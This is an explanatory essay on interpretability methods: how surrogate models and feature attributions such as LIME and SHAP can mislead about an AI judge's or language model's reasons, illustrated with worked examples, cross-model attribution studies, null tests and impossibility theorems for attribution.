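A surrogate can predict a judge's verdicts from a feature that has no effect on them, as long as that feature usually occurs alongside one that does. Suppose a judge gives an answer two points for every 100 words, regardless of how many sources it cites. If a researcher collects four answers and the longer ones also cite more sources, a surrogate could predict which answers score higher by counting sources.

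| Answer | Length in words | Sources cited | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 200 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 300 | 3 | 6 |
| D | 400 | 4 | 8 |

One surrogate gives two points per 100 words, and another gives two points per source. Both have an R² of 1, and so does a mixture that gives one point per 100 words and one per source. More answers in which length and sources rise together would fit all three equally well, so the researcher needs an answer in which they don't. When she adds 200 words of padding to B, the first surrogate predicts a score of 8 and the second predicts 4. The judge gives 8, so length was the cause.

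Real features rarely match this perfectly, but a strong correlation is enough, as it was for accuracy and helpfulness scores. A surrogate that used only sources would keep its high R² on new answers with the same correlation, so testing on held-out data wouldn't reveal the mistake. A surrogate can also use the wrong features by accident. In Singh and Anand's known-answer tests, a simple ranker came close to the right order using mostly wrong words.

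How much a surrogate reveals about causes depends on how it was fitted. A formula that predicts verdicts from criterion scores is fitted to answers as they come, with their correlations intact. LIME's random deletions break the correlations between words, so its weights do carry information about causes. But those weights describe the effects of deletion, which often leaves unnatural text, and don't reveal the steps inside the model that produced the output.

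### Models that agree on the answer but not on the evidence

The same distinction matters when researchers use one model to explain another. Many closed models have undisclosed internals, so researchers often study an open model instead and hope that their findings carry over. *Surrogate Fidelity* (June 2026), by researchers at Meta, measures how well this works for eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

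They used 3,270 questions from BoolQ, a set of true/false questions that each come with a short passage. For each question, they recorded the log-odds that a model gave to "true" over "false". They removed one sentence at a time from the prompt, which contains the instructions, passage and question. The resulting change in log-odds is that sentence's attribution.

The researchers compared each pair of models by r², the squared correlation between their numbers. This equals the R² of the best straight-line conversion from one model's numbers to the other's, so two models agree perfectly if they show the same pattern on different scales. The median r² over the 55 pairs was 0.72 for the predictions and 0.45 for the attributions. The median r² changed a good deal when they looked only at certain questions.

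| Questions included | Median r², predictions | Median r², attributions | Pairs that agree more on predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 | 55 of 55 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 | 52 of 55 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 | 19 of 55 |
| Both models correct | 0.88 | 0.59 | 55 of 55 |
| Both correct, answer is "true" | 0.21 | 0.56 | 3 of 55 |
| Both correct, answer is "false" | 0.20 | 0.51 | 2 of 55 |

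Prediction agreement is lower within each answer class than overall because much of the overall agreement comes from the difference between the classes. Suppose two models both give average log-odds of +5 when the answer is "true" and −5 when it is "false", and vary independently around these averages with a standard deviation of 2. If the two classes are equally common, the models' r² is 0.74 overall but zero within either class, because they agree only on which answer is right. Agreement on attributions hardly changes when the classes are separated, since each attribution is a difference between two log-odds for the same question, and the gap between the classes cancels out.

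The reversal in the last two rows is partly due to selection. Keeping only the questions that both models got right removes every case where either model's log-odds were on the wrong side of zero. The remaining log-odds cover a narrower range, which tends to lower a correlation. The researchers present this comparison as a diagnostic alongside the overall results.

The figures 0.72 and 0.45 therefore don't show that models agree strongly on how confident to be and weakly on the evidence. But 0.45 is low enough to matter by itself, because one model's attributions typically leave more than half of the variation in another's unexplained. Random variation between runs explains almost none of this disagreement. The researchers ran every model five times, and correcting for the variation raised the median only from 0.451 to 0.455. When they deleted single words instead of sentences, the median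 for attributions fell to 0.17.

A stand-in works much better for some questions than others. Qwen 2.5 14B was the best open stand-in for the closed model GPT-4o. The researchers ranked the questions by how strongly a single passage sentence supported Qwen's answer. In the top third, Qwen and GPT-4o had the same most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the other questions. Within that top third, picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 63% of the time, and picking at random 29%. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not predict whether the two models relied on the same sentence.

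This method is least useful for explaining mistakes. When one of the closed or hosted models answered wrongly and Qwen made the same mistake, the sentence that most influenced that model was in Qwen's top third 66% to 80% of the time. When Qwen answered correctly, this fell to 40% to 49%. An auditor who wants to know why a closed model made an error therefore needs a stand-in that makes the same error. The method also worked poorly when the answer was "false", probably because such answers often depend on something the passage leaves out, which can't be tested by deleting sentences.

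Access to a model's internals didn't solve the problem either. Attention weights, which control how much a model draws on each part of its input, were very similar across the open models, with a median r² of 0.90. Yet one model's average attention to a sentence accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions, or about 20% if the direction of the effect was ignored. So two models can attend to the same sentences and still respond differently when those sentences are removed.

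All the closed models in the study date from 2024 or 2025. The researchers left out Claude and GPT-5 because their interfaces don't provide the necessary probabilities.

### Explanations borrowed from cheaper models

*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable result. To save money, they fit LIME or Kernel SHAP to a cheap model and use the resulting explanations for an expensive one. In tests on 12 models and seven tasks, they report over 90% fidelity at 9.5% of the cost.

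The method screens the stand-in twice. First, it takes up to 50 inputs on which both models give the same answer and fits one surrogate to each model. It measures how well both surrogates match the expensive model, and computes for each input

d = (fidelity of the borrowed surrogate) − 0.9 × (fidelity of the expensive model's own surrogate)

The stand-in passes if the 95% confidence interval for the average d lies entirely above zero. The method then compares the two models' answers on every new input. If the answers match, it uses the stand-in's explanation. Otherwise, it generates one from the expensive model.

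The first check recalculates the interval after every input and stops as soon as the result is clear, so a poor stand-in has several chances to pass by luck. Still, on average, 98.9% of the stand-ins that passed met the 90% standard.

The "90%" is a ratio, not the share of outputs that the borrowed surrogate matches. The table gives that share for LIME explanations of GPT-4o.

| Dataset | GPT-4o's own surrogate | From Qwen 2.5 7B | From Qwen 2.5 14B |
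|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 91.7% | 89.6% | 86.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 88.0% | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Natural Questions (short answers) | 97.7% | 89.4% | 91.5% |
| Large Movie Review (whole reviews) | 78.4% | 70.9% | 73.5% |
| Fake News | 84.0% | 78.3% | 80.2% |
| Web Questions (short answers) | 90.1% | 84.3% | 85.2% |

On whole film reviews, for instance, Qwen 7B's surrogate matched 70.9% of GPT-4o's outputs, which is 90.4% of what GPT-4o's own surrogate achieved.

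The reported average of 9.5% of the original cost for GPT-4o assumes that the stand-in runs on the user's own hardware and that this hardware costs nothing. With paid access to the best stand-in, the average is about 13%, and for MMLU it is 21%.

An uneven split of labels may also have raised some of these scores. In the preprint that Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title, surrogates fitted to the smallest Qwen model matched 98.8% of that model's own labels on SST, but only 26.4% of GPT-4o's and 12.7% of GPT-4o mini's. This is probably because the small model gives almost every text the same label. With only two labels, a surrogate that always gave the opposite one would match about 74% of GPT-4o's labels and 87% of GPT-4o mini's. Surrogates fitted to Qwen 14B matched 86.3% and 91.3%, which is about 13 points higher for GPT-4o but only four points higher for GPT-4o mini.

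### Do the two studies conflict?

A surrogate that matches a model's outputs doesn't necessarily show why the model decided, because it can match the labels without matching the attributions. Suppose a text has two sentences, and two models each start with log-odds of 1 for "positive". In the cheap model, the first sentence adds 3 and the second adds 1. In the expensive model, the first adds 1 and the second adds 3. Both models label the text "positive" whichever sentences are removed, since the log-odds always stay above zero. A surrogate fitted to the cheap model's log-odds would therefore match every label of the expensive model but give more weight to the wrong sentence.

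The studies also chose their inputs differently. Liu and colleagues borrow an explanation only when the two models agree on the answer, whereas the main result in *Surrogate Fidelity* includes every question. The closest equivalent in that paper is the set of questions both models answered correctly, where the median r² for attributions was 0.59. Screening for agreement probably helps, but two models that agree on an answer can still differ a lot in which parts of the input affect it.

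Liu and colleagues provide some evidence about causes. They used borrowed explanations to decide which worked examples to remove from GPT-4o's prompts while keeping at least 90% of its performance. Averaged over eight tasks, they removed 55% of the examples this way, compared with 60% using GPT-4o's own explanations and 46% by random deletion. The borrowed explanations therefore gave about two-thirds of the improvement over random deletion that GPT-4o's own explanations did.

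In another test, the researchers added misleading examples to the prompts until GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 80%, then removed every example with a negative attribution. On SST, accuracy rose to 94.0% with borrowed explanations and 94.2% with GPT-4o's own, compared with 87.1% after random deletion. These tests changed the expensive model's input and measured the result, so they are better evidence than label agreement that the attributions identified parts of the input that affected the output. However, they covered only whole examples, and borrowed attributions for single words may be much less reliable.

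### Testing an explanation against chance

A method can produce a convincing explanation regardless of what the model is doing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) takes its title from a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found apparent brain activity related to the photographs. The analysis had tested thousands of points in the scan without correcting for the number of tests, so some points passed by chance.

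The paper argues that research on explaining AI has the same problem. Several popular methods, including feature attribution, produce plausible explanations even for neural networks with random, untrained parameters. It therefore proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and a test against explicit alternatives. It also discusses whether the data could identify a single explanation. In the example of length and sources, the first four answers were not enough to identify one.

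The simplest null test for a LIME surrogate is to shuffle the black-box outputs among the perturbations and refit. For the eight versions of "Friendly but slow", weighted equally, surrogates fitted to shuffled outputs would have an average R² of 3/7, or 0.43, far below the actual surrogate's 0.986. With 5,000 perturbations of a review with 29 distinct words, the average would be below 0.01, so almost any real pattern would pass this test.

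That test is too easy for most purposes because it checks only whether the output depends on the words at all, and an untrained network's output does too. Someone who claims that a classifier has learned to treat "slow" as a complaint should also fit surrogates to untrained copies of the classifier. If "slow" often gets a similar weight in those surrogates, the original weight is no evidence of learning. The surrogates of the untrained copies may also be faithful, so fidelity alone can't support a claim about what the classifier learned.

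*Surrogate Fidelity* shows how much the choice of null test matters. The two models' attributions agreed with a median r² of 0.45. Agreement fell to zero when the researchers shuffled one model's attributions among all sentences. It fell only to 0.175 when they shuffled among sentences with the same role and position, in questions with the same correct answer and the same answers from both models. Most of this remaining agreement came from deleting the question itself, which moves any model away from the answer it gave. For sentences in the passage, r² was 0.40 before shuffling and 0.02 after the stricter shuffle, so the models do respond in partly similar ways to the content of those sentences.

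A similar shuffle could test whether criterion scores explain a judge's verdicts. For example, a researcher could shuffle accuracy scores among answers of about the same length and refit the formula. If R² hardly falls, the accuracy score was mostly a substitute for length.

When a judge's verdicts have some random variation, attributions also need a correction for multiple tests. If none of 20 sentences has any effect, testing each at the usual 5% level will still flag one on average.

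### What attributions can't guarantee

Attributions can't reliably answer some questions about a model, however carefully they are calculated. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and linear if its attributions for a sum of models are the sums of the attributions for each model. If the model could be any member of a moderately rich family, such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how it behaves near the input.

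Suppose a lender's model uses only income. It gives an applicant who earns $50,000 a score of 5, and the baseline score is 3. Any complete method must give income an attribution of +2. But the score might keep rising with income, or it might peak at $40,000 and be falling at $50,000. The attribution is +2 in both cases, so the applicant can't tell from it whether earning slightly more would help. In a model that adds up separate effects of several features, SHAP gives each feature the attribution it would have alone, so the problem remains.

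The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't imply that SHAP is usually no better than guessing on trained models. A reader who already knows that the score always rises with income can draw the right conclusion from the +2. The theorem doesn't cover LIME because LIME isn't complete.

SHAP and LIME can still hide the effect of deleting a word. For example, suppose three classifiers all return 1 when a text contains both "refund" and "broken" and 0 when it contains neither. When it contains only one of the words, the first classifier returns 0, the second 0.5 and the third 1. SHAP gives each word an attribution of 0.5 in all three cases, and so does LIME if it weights all four combinations of the words equally. Yet deleting one word from the full text lowers the output by 1, 0.5 and 0 respectively. LIME's R² is 1 for the second classifier and 2/3 for the other two, so it shows that the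 linear fit misses something but can't distinguish the first classifier from the third.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model on it directly. To learn what happens without "refund", one can delete the word and run the classifier only once more.

### When prediction is enough

For some purposes, a surrogate only needs to agree with the judge's verdicts, even if its attributions differ from the judge's reasons. A developer who wants to forecast a judge's next verdict can use the number of sources as long as it stays correlated with length. A company can use a cheap surrogate to decide which answers to send to an expensive judge, or to estimate where a new chatbot would finish on a leaderboard. Both need good predictions on new answers of the usual kind, and can check for that on held-out verdicts.

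These forecasts can fail once people act on them. If the developer adds two sources to answer B without making it longer, the source-counting surrogate predicts a rise from 4 points to 8, but the judge still gives 4. If many developers do the same, sources and length will no longer be correlated, and the surrogate will become worse at forecasting too.

Anyone who wants to change an outcome therefore needs to know what causes it. This includes a developer trying to improve an answer, a benchmark designer trying to remove a judge's bias towards length, and a lender telling a rejected applicant what to do differently. They can use a surrogate to find likely causes, but should then change the input and check whether the real model's output changes as the surrogate predicted. An auditor certifying that an author's identity doesn't affect a judge's verdicts needs the same test, because a surrogate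 may give identity no weight when another feature carries the same information.

Tests on inputs and outputs can't settle every claim about why a model decided as it did. If a judge favours one chatbot's answers, changing their style can show whether style matters. But the judge might recognise the chatbot from its style or simply favour the style itself, and if both would lead to the same verdicts, the test can't distinguish them. To do that, researchers would need to examine the judge's internal computation.
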